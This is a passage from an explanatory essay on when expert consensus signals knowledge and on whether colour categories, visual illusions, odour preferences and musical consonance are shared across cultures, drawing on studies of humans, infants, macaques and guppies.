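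The rival explanations include luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped watch. Another is what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, in which a shared bias or misleading evidence keeps people wrong despite their efforts. Experts may also agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a joint report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses. They worried that looking divided would let physicists take over the subject, and they doubted the public could cope with uncertainty.

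Miller proposes three conditions that together make such explanations unlikely:

- The experts share standards of evidence and basic terms, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
- Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, in ways that include their interests and sources of funding.

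He treats all of these as matters of degree. To show why diversity of evidence is not enough, he imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both patient surveys and chemical studies of smoke. Then it turns out that tobacco companies paid for all the research. The evidence is still varied, but the funding is now a better explanation of why it all supports the same conclusion.

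Aviezer Tucker, another philosopher, held that knowledge best explains a consensus if the group is large, nobody has coerced it, and its members share no bias or interest that could account for their agreement. Miller replies that different biases can push people towards the same mistake. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most doctors thought that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 paper seemed to have refuted the theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would from one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria to challenge the acid theory.

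Tucker also relies on many separate biases being unlikely to produce complete agreement. This is true but proves little, because scientific consensus is rarely complete. If 100 people each independently have a 95 percent chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it only 0.6 percent of the time, but at least 90 will accept it about 99 percent of the time.

Sherif's groups mostly fail Miller's conditions. They used the same unit, but their only evidence came from looking at a light in the dark, and they were all subject to the same illusion. The trio with the finger was right when it briefly had a second kind of evidence. An outsider would have had more trouble spotting the problem with Asch's majorities. A visitor to the classroom would have heard half a dozen students with ordinary eyesight agree about a simple fact, without knowing that they were all following the experimenter's instructions.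 The tobacco case had the same problem on a larger scale.

The consensus that human activity is warming the climate shows much stronger signs of knowledge. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reports that Naomi Oreskes examined abstracts of research papers on global climate change and found none that rejected the consensus. The evidence includes laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, thermometer records, and satellite readings. The satellite readings show the upper atmosphere cooling while the air below it warms, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. The researchers have also had somewhat diverse interests. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records and set up a project to reanalyse them, partly funded by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. By 2012 he had concluded that the warming was real and that humans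 had caused almost all of it.

Oreskes argues that the climate consensus deserves trust because the theory has made successful predictions and survived attempts to refute it. Miller objects that the consensus then adds nothing to the case for the theory, since the same evidence would support it even if only a minority of scientists accepted it. His logic is right, but the point matters mainly to people who can assess the evidence themselves. Everyone else needs to know whether evidence produced the agreement among those people.

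Jacob Stegenga disputes whether diversity is needed even for that. He thinks stricter methods for weighing evidence could serve the same purpose, and that too many perspectives may make it harder to settle on an assessment. Stricter methods might work in a field where they leave little room for interpretation. In the tobacco case, though, people have to choose and apply the methods, and a reader would still want to know who was paying those people.

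### Goldman on truth and Longino on criticism

Alvin Goldman judges social practices by whether they tend to give people true beliefs. He applies the same standard to agreement. Suppose a guru makes a claim and a disciple agrees. The disciple's agreement should change our confidence in the claim by this factor:

P(disciple agrees | claim is true) / P(disciple agrees | claim is false)

A disciple who repeats whatever the guru says would agree with a claim whether it was true or false, so the disciple's agreement leaves the odds that the claim is true unchanged (a factor of 1). If the disciple thinks critically, and agrees with 90 percent of the guru's true claims but only 60 percent of the false ones, agreement multiplies those odds by 1.5. Asch drew a similar conclusion from his experiments, writing that a useful consensus requires people to "contribute independently".

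Miller thinks that Goldman's focus on separate routes to a belief undervalues discussion and teamwork. Members of a large research group depend on each other's results, and we often trust them more because of this. This is a fair objection to treating all influence as a reason for distrust, but Goldman's formula can allow for such cases if discussion makes people better at rejecting false claims.

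Helen Longino argues that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, and that a community is objective to the extent that its members can criticise one another effectively. She sets four requirements: there must be public places for criticism, such as journals; members must respond to criticism; they must share public standards for judging theories; and they must give everyone a hearing according to ability and expertise instead of rank. The reasoning, as Miller explains in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, is that even a reflective and open-minded scientist cannot get rid of every bias alone, but colleagues with other assumptions may notice what that scientist takes for granted.

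Goldman objects that Longino's procedural requirements are either too easy or too hard to meet. Creationists with their own peer-reviewed journal might meet them on a generous reading, and biologists who decline to debate creationists might fail them on a strict one. The objection shows that good procedure cannot guarantee knowledge, but Longino also requires that a theory fit its subject closely enough for the purpose at hand.

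Goldman's standard seems more basic than Longino's, because criticism would have little point if it never brought anyone closer to the truth. But someone who could check which practices lead to true answers on a question would not need to consult the consensus. Longino's requirements are more useful to an outsider, who can find out whether a field publishes its critics without knowing whether the critics are right.

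Neither account helps much when everyone in a group experiences the same illusion. Sherif's participants, who watched a stationary light in a dark room, could have met all of Longino's requirements, debated their estimates at length, and still have agreed that the light had moved.

### Biases that everyone shares

Miller compares social diversity to the design of a clinical trial. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random so that age, diet and influences nobody has thought of will tend to balance out. Similarly, a diverse group of experts offers some protection against biases that nobody has noticed. But randomisation can only balance things that vary. If every patient in a trial smokes, comparing them with each other will not reveal what smoking does. Likewise, recruiting experts from more countries, classes and political parties will not dilute a bias that all humans share.

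In related experiments in Ankara, at Harvard and at Columbia, Sherif told people that the light would move to the left or the right. Most of them usually saw it move the way he had suggested. The light was fixed, yet people in all three places saw it move, and a committee drawn equally from each would have seen it move too.

Comparing people's judgements can still reveal a bias if it does not push them all in the same direction. Nineteenth-century observers sometimes saw stars wander on dark nights. Sherif credits Schweizer with discovering in 1858 that this was an illusion, by noticing that observers all saw the stars move but disagreed about the direction. Sherif stopped asking his groups how the light had moved because he feared they would discover that its movement was also an illusion.

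A bias that affects everyone in the same way may produce no disagreement that would reveal it. Nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon than high in the sky, so asking more people would not expose the error. A camera does not have a human visual system, so its photographs show the moon at about the same size in both places.

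## Where do colour categories come from?

The wavelengths of light change smoothly across a rainbow, so no instrument can show where green stops and blue starts. People still see bands, and speakers of unrelated languages often name similar ones. Colour is probably the best-studied case of shared judgement, partly because researchers can show much the same hues to villagers, babies and monkeys.

### From light to hue

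Most people's eyes have three types of cone, the cells that make colour vision possible. L cones are most sensitive to long wavelengths, M cones to medium ones and S cones to short ones. Together they reduce all the light from a surface to three numbers, and two mixtures of light that produce the same three numbers look identical. A phone screen has no yellow lights, for example, but a mixture of its red and green lights can look exactly like pure yellow light. Nearly everyone would agree that these physically different lights match, because people share the same physiology. An animal with different cones might tell the two lights apart.

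Other cells then compare the cones' responses, some setting L against M and others setting S against L and M combined. If we use these two comparisons, known as opponent signals, as the axes of a graph, the hues form a circle around grey. The circle helps explain why people put orange between red and yellow, but it has no gaps where one word would have to end and the next begin. People can tell nearly two million colours apart but recall names for only about 30 categories, according to *NICE* (Parraga and Akbarinia, 2016).

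The opponent signals don't line up neatly with familiar colours either. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* points out that yellow covers a narrow range of angles on this circle, while green and purple cover wide ones. Something beyond this early stage of vision must therefore help determine which hues each name covers.

### What languages have in common

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that languages draw on the same eleven basic colour categories: black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, orange, pink and grey. Languages with only two basic terms divide dark from light. If there is a third term, it is for red. Green and yellow come next, then blue, then the rest. But Berlin and Kay interviewed speakers of only 20 languages. Most of these speakers lived around San Francisco and also knew English, which could have produced some of the agreement.

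The World Color Survey largely dealt with that problem. From 1976, researchers showed 330 coloured chips to speakers of 110 unwritten languages in small, non-industrial societies, averaging 24 speakers per language (*Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*). Kay and Terry Regier later found the centre of each colour term in each language and measured how tightly the centres clustered across languages. For comparison, they created 1,000 simulated surveys by rotating each language's terms around the hue circle by a random amount. The terms clustered more tightly in the real survey than in any of the simulated ones.

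This result would be close to impossible if communities placed their colour words freely, but it leaves plenty of room for variation. In *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, Jraissati and Douven (2017) note that Zuni, a language of New Mexico, has no separate term for orange and includes those colours with yellow. Speakers of one language can also disagree. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many test colours unnamed and agreed on names for few of the rest. Yet in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) found early forms of the usual categories in how individual Hadza used their words.

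The chips may have contributed to the pattern. In a comment on the Hadza work, *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* objects that the chips varied greatly in saturation, or vividness, so people may have agreed most about the most vivid ones. Lindsey and colleagues accept that vividness is related to agreement but stand by their conclusions. The same worry applies to the World Color Survey, because its chips are as vivid as each hue allows, and the strongest reds and yellows are more vivid than the strongest blues and greens. That difference partly reflects how human cones respond to light, so it isn't just a fault of the chips.

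### The Dani and the Berinmo

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch looked for colour categories in people who had no words for them. The Dani of highland New Guinea had two basic colour terms, roughly "dark and cool" and "light and warm". In experiments she published in 1972, Rosch showed them a coloured chip, took it away, and asked them to find it among many others. They remembered typical examples of English categories, such as a very good red, better than in-between colours. This seemed to show that the categories came before the words.

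However, a typical red is also vivid, so it is easy to pick out from an array. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, repeated the work with speakers of Berinmo in Papua New Guinea, who have five basic terms. One of these covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another covers yellow, orange and some greens. People again gave more correct answers for typical English colours, but they also chose those colours more often when they answered incorrectly. Once the researchers allowed for this, the advantage disappeared. English speakers were better at telling colours apart across the border between blue and green, and Berinmo speakers across the border between the two Berinmo terms, but neither group had an advantage at the other's border.

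Rosch's memory results are therefore weak evidence for inborn categories. But the Berinmo results don't show that languages can divide colours in any way at all. Roberson and her co-authors accepted that languages group similar colours together, and that no language should therefore have a word that covers yellow and blue but not the green between them.

### What babies distinguish

Babies look longer at things that seem new, so researchers can test them before they can talk. In *Biological origins of color categorization*, Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017) showed infants aged four to six months one hue repeatedly and then introduced another. Separate groups saw 13 different pairs of hues, according to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, which reanalyses the data. The infants' reactions divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These divisions matched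 common ones in the World Color Survey, and some of the borders fell along the axes of the opponent signals.

The babies almost certainly didn't know any colour words, but they had been looking at coloured things for months. Adults who already have colour categories choose a baby's toys and clothes, and a box of red, yellow and blue bricks is not a random sample of hues. The babies also all came from one culture, though Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do* quotes Anna Franklin, who worked on the study, as expecting similar results elsewhere.

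Testing younger babies wouldn't rule out the effects of exposure, because babies have already had that exposure by the time they can see the hues well enough for the test. Newborns detect very little colour, and *Infant color perception* (Skelton, Maule and Franklin, 2022) describes how much their colour vision develops over the next six months.

### Four monkeys and 64 hues

Rhesus macaques have almost the same visual system as humans but no language. If vision alone gives people shared colour categories, macaques should have them too. Garside, Chang and colleagues tested this in *The origin of color categories* (2024) with four adult male macaques, who completed 209,456 trials.

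On each trial, a monkey saw a disc in one of 64 hues for three-quarters of a second. After a brief grey screen, four more discs appeared. One was an exact match, and the computer chose the other three at random from the remaining 63 hues. The monkey got a drink only if it looked at the exact match. Because this never taught the monkeys a category, the researchers could look for categories in their mistakes. A monkey with a category for green should tend to confuse nearby hues with ones closer to its most typical green. In earlier experiments of this kind, English speakers' mistakes had leaned towards four hues, roughly pink, orange, green and blue.

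The monkeys' mistakes leaned towards only two hues, a peach and a teal. All four animals showed signs of this pattern, so they seemed to share two categories. But an error in the colour map used to choose the hues could also produce it. The researchers had spaced the 64 hues evenly on CIELUV, a standard map meant to place equally different colours at equal distances. Suppose the map is wrong, and neighbouring hues near teal look more alike than neighbouring hues elsewhere. A monkey that has just seen a hue on the edge of this region will find more near-matches on the teal side, and will choose them by mistake more often, even if it has no category for teal.

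The two explanations predict different mistakes. Take two neighbouring hues, A and B, where B is closer to the middle of a supposed category. A monkey that has the category should mistake A for B more often than B for A. If the map is merely uneven, the two mistakes should be equally common.

Garside and colleagues built a statistical model of each explanation, with the same number of adjustable values in both. The uneven map fitted the monkeys' combined choices better, including in all 100 repeats of the analysis on random samples of the trials. The researchers concluded that macaques share no colour categories.

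One monkey's mistakes were also biased towards pea green, with the asymmetry that a real category predicts. The other monkeys did not share this category, so Garside and colleagues call it private. They take it as evidence that a monkey can form a colour category without language, and that their method would have found shared categories if there had been any. The evidence for both claims is rather weak. Even for this monkey, the uneven map fitted the choices better overall than the category model did. The monkey also had a small lesion in its visual cortex, although the researchers showed it the discs only in the unaffected half of its visual field.

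When the researchers reanalysed data from English speakers, the category model fitted better than the uneven map, though there were signs of both. Humans therefore seem to have something that the monkeys lacked. Language is an obvious candidate, but the study can't show that it is responsible, because human and macaque brains differ in many other ways. Most of the human data also came from a different version of the task, in which people chose from a continuous ring of colours and got no feedback. The study also can't show what a person who grew up without language would do.

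The choice of hues also limits the study. Garside and colleagues kept all 64 equally light and vivid, which left out good examples of red and yellow. These categories are among the most widespread in the world's languages, and so among the most likely to be inborn. Still, the results make it harder to argue that cones and opponent signals alone produce shared categories of blue and green, since the macaques had much the same cones and signals as humans.

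### Simple vocabularies that still work

If people aren't born with colour categories, something else must explain why languages divide colours in similar ways. One proposal is that every vocabulary is a compromise between simplicity and precision. Having more colour words lets speakers describe shades more precisely but makes the language harder to learn, and nobody could learn a word for every visible shade.

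Imagine a line of hues 12 steps long, where people need to talk about every part equally often. A speaker names a hue, and the listener guesses the middle of the range that the word covers.

| Number of words | Best borders | Listener's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 steps |
| 2 | At 6 | 1.5 steps |
| 3 | At 4 and 8 | 1 step |
| 4 | At 3, 6 and 9 | 0.75 steps |

With two words, the average error is 1.5 steps if the border is in the middle and almost 1.9 if it is at 3, so the border belongs in the middle. Adding a third word reduces the error by half a step, and adding a fourth reduces it by only a quarter. If a community finds an extra word worth learning only when it reduces the error by at least 0.4 steps, it will stop at three. Another community with the same needs will do best with the same borders, even if the two have never met and nobody in either was born with colour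 categories.

If the line were bent into a perfectly even circle and divided among three words, we could rotate all the borders together by any amount without making the listener's guesses worse. The position of the borders would then be a convention in Lewis's sense, since endless alternatives would work equally well. But the real hue circle is uneven, partly because some hues can be more vivid than others, so some rotations work better.

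Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used this idea to test real languages. In their theory, the best vocabulary is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

I(M;W) measures the vocabulary's complexity, which is how much information the words carry about the speaker's intended meaning. I(W;U) measures its accuracy, which is how much information the words give a listener about the actual colour. Both are in bits, so two equally common words with sharp borders have a complexity of 1 bit, and three have about 1.6. The number β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity. At β = 1 a single word is best, and more categories appear as β rises. The best-fitting values of β for the languages averaged about 1.03, so accuracy has only slightly more weight than simplicity.

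The researchers then made 39 altered versions of each language by rotating its colour terms around the hue circle. In 93 percent of cases, the real language struck a better balance than all of its altered versions. The theory also explains why people often disagree about colours near a border. A vocabulary can be efficient even when the borders between its categories are blurred, and the theory predicts that speakers will use the name of an emerging category inconsistently.

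The theory makes an important error in predicting that yellow should appear before black, white and red. The simplest vocabularies in the survey have those three and no dominant word for yellow. The theory also carries some risk of circularity, because Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated how often people need each colour from the naming data. They guarded against this by testing the theory on languages they had left out of the estimate. When they assumed instead that people need all colours equally often, the predicted categories matched the real ones less well.

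An earlier version of the theory failed with larger vocabularies. In 2007, Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal divided the chips into three to six groups, making chips within a group as similar as possible and chips in different groups as different as possible. The results resembled the colour categories of real languages. Jraissati and Douven tried the same rule with eleven groups. The result had no red category, and split the chips that French speakers call *rouge* between orange and a dark purple. It also included cyan and teal, neither of which is a basic category in French. This kind of efficiency may explain a language's first few colour words better than its later ones.

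Nobody designs a vocabulary to be efficient, so the theory needs to explain how vocabularies become efficient. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication* (2023) simulated a possible process with artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples. Each generation learned colour words from the previous one and then used them to communicate. The resulting vocabularies were efficient and similar to human ones, while learning alone or communication alone gave less clear results. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues also found human-like efficiency in networks playing a colour game, and concluded that it does not depend on human biology. That conclusion seems too strong, because the game used a map of colour based on human vision, but the result does suggest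 that a community can develop an efficient vocabulary without inborn categories.

The same account has had some success with words for family members, containers, seasons and numbers, so it isn't specific to colour.

### The things that have colours

Some colours may get names because they are the colours of things people talk about. Edward Gibson and colleagues found in 2017 that objects people pick out tend to be warm-coloured, while backgrounds such as sky and foliage tend to be cool, and that languages convey warm colours more precisely than cool ones. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues replied in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), where they argued that the structure of human colour perception also contributes to this difference in precision.

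de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, found a way for objects to produce categories without any communication. They took a network that had learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, and trained a new final layer to sort coloured words by hue. When they shifted the training hues, the borders mostly stayed where they were, dividing the hue circle into about seven regions. Human volunteers put their borders in largely similar places. A network that had learned from the same photographs to distinguish natural scenes from artificial ones did not develop such human-like categories.

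This suggests that telling objects apart is enough to make some colour borders useful. But people had named the objects and photographed them with cameras designed for human eyes, so the network's categories don't come purely from the world's surfaces.

### How firm the borders are

Even one person's colour borders can move within minutes. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026) had people play a game with a blue sword in one hand and a green one in the other. Players had to hit each cube that flew towards them with the sword that better matched its coloured stripe. When the researchers shifted the whole range of stripes towards blue, the border between "blue" and "green" responses moved about half as far in the same direction. The border between pink and purple moved in the same way. The dividing line also moved in a game where every stripe was a shade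 of green, so there was no border between colour words to anchor it.

These results show that a border measured in a laboratory depends partly on which other colours people have just seen. Two laboratories may therefore agree on a border partly because they use the same range of hues. The players were matching colours quickly, so the results don't show that the meaning of "blue" changes every few minutes.

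Language might also make borders firmer by changing how people see. The best-known evidence came from Greek, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue. In 2009 Guillaume Thierry and colleagues reported that Greek speakers had a stronger early brain response to changes between light and dark blue than to changes between light and dark green. *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* (Martinovic, Delov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Russian speakers, who also have two basic words for blue, and found no reliable difference. In further experiments, the response followed changes in contrast, whatever the colours were called. Colour words may still affect slower judgements and memory, as they seemed to for the Berinmo, but there is now much less reason to think that they affect the earliest stages of sight.

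### Surfaces, eyes and words

A tomato's skin reflects different light as it ripens, so people can use its colour to predict ripeness. This change would happen even if nobody had a word for red.

Physiology determines which differences in light people can see, which lights look identical, and the order of hues around the circle. It also makes the circle uneven, which probably explains much of the resemblance between languages that have never been in contact. People with unusual L or M cones pick a different wavelength as pure yellow than people with ordinary cones do. Physiology may also supply a few ready-made categories, but this remains an open question. The infant results are the best evidence that it does, and the macaque results are evidence against it, at least for the hues Garside and colleagues tested.

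A community's language determines how many basic colour categories it has and roughly where each one ends, within limits set by eyes, surfaces and the need to be understood. Language may also turn private categories into shared ones, much as players in the naming game settled on one name for a face. A Russian speaker uses different basic words for the colours of a summer sky and a navy coat, while an English speaker calls both blue. They could agree on which paint samples match the sky and the coat, and neither would be wrong if the Russian speaker counted two basic colours and the English speaker counted one.

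## Do illusions, smells and musical harmony strike people alike everywhere?

Russian and English speakers who name shades of blue differently are only classifying what they see. Someone who calls a smell foul or a chord harsh is also evaluating it, and a community might shape that evaluation even if everyone perceives the same thing. Illusions, smells and chords involve evaluation to different degrees. We can check with a ruler whether two lines in an illusion are the same length, but we have no instrument for checking whether someone is mistaken to enjoy the smell of fish sauce.

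### Lines with fins

In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published a figure with two lines of equal length. One has ordinary arrowheads, like `<----->`. The other has fins that open outwards, like `>-----<`, and it looks longer even after people have measured both.

Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits made the figure famous outside the study of vision. In the 1960s they tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, from San hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari to residents of Evanston, Illinois. Each person saw 12 versions, in which the lines differed in length by varying amounts, and said which line was longer. The score was the number of answers that matched the illusion. The Evanston groups scored high and most non-European groups scored lower. The San hardly seemed to experience the illusion.

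Segall and his colleagues suggested that people learn the illusion by living among straight edges and square corners. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that outward fins resemble the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the floor and ceiling, while arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building. If two things make images of the same size in the eye, the more distant one must be larger, so someone who has learned to see the fins as corners will see the line that seems further away as longer. People who grew up among round huts would have had little chance to learn this.

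In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues used these results as a leading example in their argument that psychologists rely too heavily on "WEIRD" people, meaning those from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If they were right about the illusion, the architecture around Americans would explain why they agree that one line looks longer.

### Guppies, fingertips and new eyes

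Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. Some of their best evidence comes from guppies. Researchers rewarded the fish with food for swimming to the longer of two lines, then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure with equal lines. The guppies tended to choose the line with outward fins. They had grown up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants, and could only ever have seen its corners from the inside. Pigeons, parakeets, horses and capuchin monkeys also seem to experience the illusion. (British pet dogs, who live among as much carpentry as anyone, did not.)

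The illusion also works by touch. In a 1992 experiment, blindfolded volunteers traced raised versions of the figure with a finger. The line with arrowheads had to be about 30 percent longer than the other before the two felt equal, compared with 28 percent when people judged by eye. People blind from birth feel the illusion about as strongly as sighted people. Gregory's account can't easily explain this, because a fingertip doesn't receive a flat image of a distant corner.

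The most direct test involved nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had dense cataracts, probably from birth. Surgeons replaced the clouded lens in one eye, and the children wore a patch for two days. Soon after the patch came off, they judged several versions of the figure. All nine picked the line with outward fins every time. If each child had judged only one version, and guessed, the chance of all nine picking that line would have been 1 in 512.

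Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and nobody knew how much the children had seen earlier in life. The small sample matters little when every child gives the same answer. The children may have been able to detect light and some movement before surgery, but they could hardly have seen the corners of rooms clearly. The objection to the measure is stronger. The children only chose which line looked longer, so their answers show that they experienced the illusion but not how strongly.

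Segall's own data also fit the theory imperfectly. Mine workers near Johannesburg were among the least susceptible, though they worked among rails and tunnels. Only the San and the Zulu lived mainly in round houses, and the Zulu scored slightly above average. The researchers discarded many participants' answers as unreliable, in some groups more than half. If they had kept everyone's answers, the Zulu would have scored closer to the Western groups. Testers often worked through interpreters, and one admitted feeling an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers. Decades earlier, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had found a stronger illusion among forest-dwelling people in southern India than in any other group, including the English.

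Amir and Firestone have a very strong case against the claim that culture creates the illusion, but a weaker one against the claim that culture changes its strength. Evidence from guppies can't show whether the San and the people of Evanston see the illusion equally strongly, and Amir and Firestone's criticisms show that Segall's data can't settle that question either.

There is better evidence that surroundings may affect the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. Bremner, Doherty and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment*, tested children in Britain and Namibia. British children showed a robust illusion from the age of 7 or 8. Children in traditional villages of the Himba, a herding people, showed none until they were 9 or 10, and it remained weaker among Himba adults than British ones. The illusion was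 stronger among Namibian children in the nearest town than among those in the villages. Amir and Firestone accept that adult Himba villagers have the illusion, and point out that guppies have it too. Surroundings could still affect how strong the illusion is and when it appears.

### Rectangles or circles

The Coffer illusion is different because it can be seen correctly in two ways. To most British and American viewers, it looks like a panelled door with rows of sunken rectangles. The stripes between the panels also form circles, which these viewers may take a while to find. Ivan Kroupin of the London School of Economics and his colleagues showed the picture to people in Britain, the United States and Namibia. They report in *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* that 97 percent of the British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while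 96 percent of Himba from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first.

Poor translation is unlikely to explain a difference that large. What the difference consists of is less clear, because the percentages combine people who never found the second shape with people who found it a moment later. Amir and Firestone suggest that work of this kind may reveal differences in attention, since both shapes are in the picture. A birdwatcher and a botanist might notice different things first in the same wood without otherwise seeing it differently.

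According to Rogers (2025), in *Culture literally changes how we see the world*, the Coffer picture was one of six illusions in the research. Another was the Café wall, in which parallel lines between staggered rows of dark and light tiles appear to slope. In *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, Kroupin's team argues that rural and urban people differ even on illusions that researchers had assumed to depend on universal mechanisms. A difference on the Café wall would be harder to explain by which shape people notice first, because the illusion concerns whether lines look parallel.

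The researchers suggest that exposure to right angles may be responsible. But Himba villagers and Londoners also differ in schooling and in how many printed pictures they have seen, so the cause is still uncertain. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks the truth may be more complicated than either side suggests. Both sides could be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Kroupin's results suggest that experience affects how people see some pictures, while Amir and Firestone's evidence shows that the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't depend on growing up in a particular culture.

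### Ten smells in a row

Fermented herring is a delicacy in Sweden, but many visitors find its smell revolting. Such differences could arise because communities teach their members which smells to like. *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures* (Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with 225 people from nine non-Western societies, including hunter-gatherers in Thailand, farmers in Ecuador and office workers in Mexico City. Each person sniffed ten pens, each containing a single type of molecule, and ranked them from most to least pleasant. One pen smelled of vanilla and another of sweat and cheese.

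The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the rankings each factor could explain:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which molecule it was | 41% |
| The person's culture | 6% |
| The individual, including random error | 54% |

(The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.) To check that the method could detect a cultural effect, the researchers simulated societies with different tastes by swapping the molecules' labels in a different way for each society. Culture's share rose to 41 percent. When they instead assigned people to societies at random, it was 2 percent, so the actual figure of 6 percent was not far above chance.

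The individual share includes people who would have given a different order an hour later, but individuals still clearly disagreed a lot. We calculate from Arshamian and colleagues' agreement scores that two people from the same society put a given pair of smells in the same order about 66 percent of the time. For people from different societies, it was 64 percent, and chance would give 50 percent. The average rankings of whole societies were much more alike, with a typical correlation of 0.82, because averaging cancels out many personal tastes.

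The choice of smells also affects the percentages. The researchers picked ten molecules that New Yorkers had rated from very unpleasant to very pleasant, and the ratings were more spread out than in 99.8 percent of random sets of ten. This was sensible, but it probably made the molecule's share larger than ten mildly pleasant smells would have. Single molecules also lack many of the associations of a real dish, so a Swede and a visitor might agree about all ten smells and still disagree about herring.

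Still, a computer model could predict the shared part of the rankings from the molecules' chemical structure. The team trained the model on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules. Its predictions for the ten matched individuals' rankings at least as well as the rankings of other people from the same society did. This suggests that human noses and brains respond to chemical structure in broadly similar ways. It doesn't show that the responses are inborn, since people everywhere encounter sweat and rotting food and could have learned similar responses to them.

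### The same order with different scores

A ranking can't show whether one society likes smells more than another, because everyone assigns the same ten positions, even people who hate all ten smells. Ratings can show this. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2026) reports how 394 people aged 3 to 81 rated 11 smells, most of them food smells, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The participants were Hadza from Tanzania, Dani from the New Guinea highlands, Pakistanis from around Lahore, and Scots from Stirling.

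The researchers ranked the smells by their average rating in each culture, and the correlation between two cultures' rankings was 0.79 on average. Culture also had a statistically significant effect on the ratings, both by itself and in interaction with the type of smell. Some invented ratings show how both results can be true.

| Smell | Society A | Society B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmine | 85 | 80 | −5 |
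| Banana | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Garlic | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Fish | 15 | 50 | +35 |

Both societies put the smells in the same order, so the correlation between their rankings is 1. But Society B's ratings are almost 14 points higher on average, which is an overall effect of culture. The gap also depends on the smell, which is an interaction between culture and smell: B is far more tolerant of fish and slightly less keen on jasmine. A researcher would therefore report complete agreement from the rankings alone, but a deep cultural divide from the fish ratings alone.

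The real rankings were less alike than these. With 11 smells, a correlation of 0.79 means that a smell's rank typically differed by about two places between two cultures. Fish came last in all four cultures, but its average rating was 48.5 among the Hadza and 13.95 among the Pakistanis.

The Hadza were divided over the smell of fish, though their average rating of 48.5 might suggest indifference. They used a simpler scale than the other groups, with only "I don't like it", "not sure" and "I like it", scored as 0, 50 and 100. The average and spread of their ratings imply that about 44 percent liked the smell, 47 percent disliked it, and the rest were unsure. Kowal and colleagues suggest that some of the Hadza lived closer to a lake and ate more fish, though they did not measure people's diets. Familiar smells did get higher ratings in general.

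Differences in how people use rating scales can also look like differences in taste. *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose* (Haddad, Medhanie and colleagues, 2010) compared Israelis with recent immigrants from rural Ethiopia. The two groups' ratings of 22 scented oils correlated at 0.75, but differed significantly for seven of the oils. The Ethiopians also used the ends of the scale more, and someone who rates a smell 28 out of 30 may not enjoy it any more than someone who rates it 22.

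Kowal and colleagues expected agreement to be greater among young children, who have had less time to learn their community's tastes, but they found no such pattern. Culture may matter little, or children may have already learned a good deal from family meals by the age of three. The second explanation fits the differences between cultures better, but the study doesn't test it directly.

### Chords in the Amazon

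Western musicians call some combinations of notes consonant, or harmonious, and others dissonant. Part of the difference is physical. A musical note contains a main frequency and multiples of it, so a note at 200 hertz also has components at 400, 600, 800 and so on. Adding a note at 300 hertz, with components at 600, 900 and 1,200, produces a mixture in which every frequency is a multiple of 100. The two notes together therefore resemble a single note at 100 hertz, a property researchers call harmonicity. This pair is a perfect fifth, one of the most consonant intervals in Western music. A pair at 200 and 283 hertz has no such simple pattern, and most Western listeners find it tense.

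Another physical property is roughness, a rapid fluttering that occurs when two components of a sound are too close in frequency for the ear to separate fully. Dissonant chords often have more roughness than consonant ones.

In 2016 Josh McDermott and colleagues tested whether people who had heard little Western music would also prefer consonance. They studied the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon who rarely perform music in groups and so seldom hear harmony. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, a review, reports that they could perceive harmonicity as Western listeners do but had no preference for it. They did share the Western dislike of roughness.

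That shared dislike makes the result more convincing, because if the Tsimane' had rated every sound the same, they might simply not have understood the task or cared about it.

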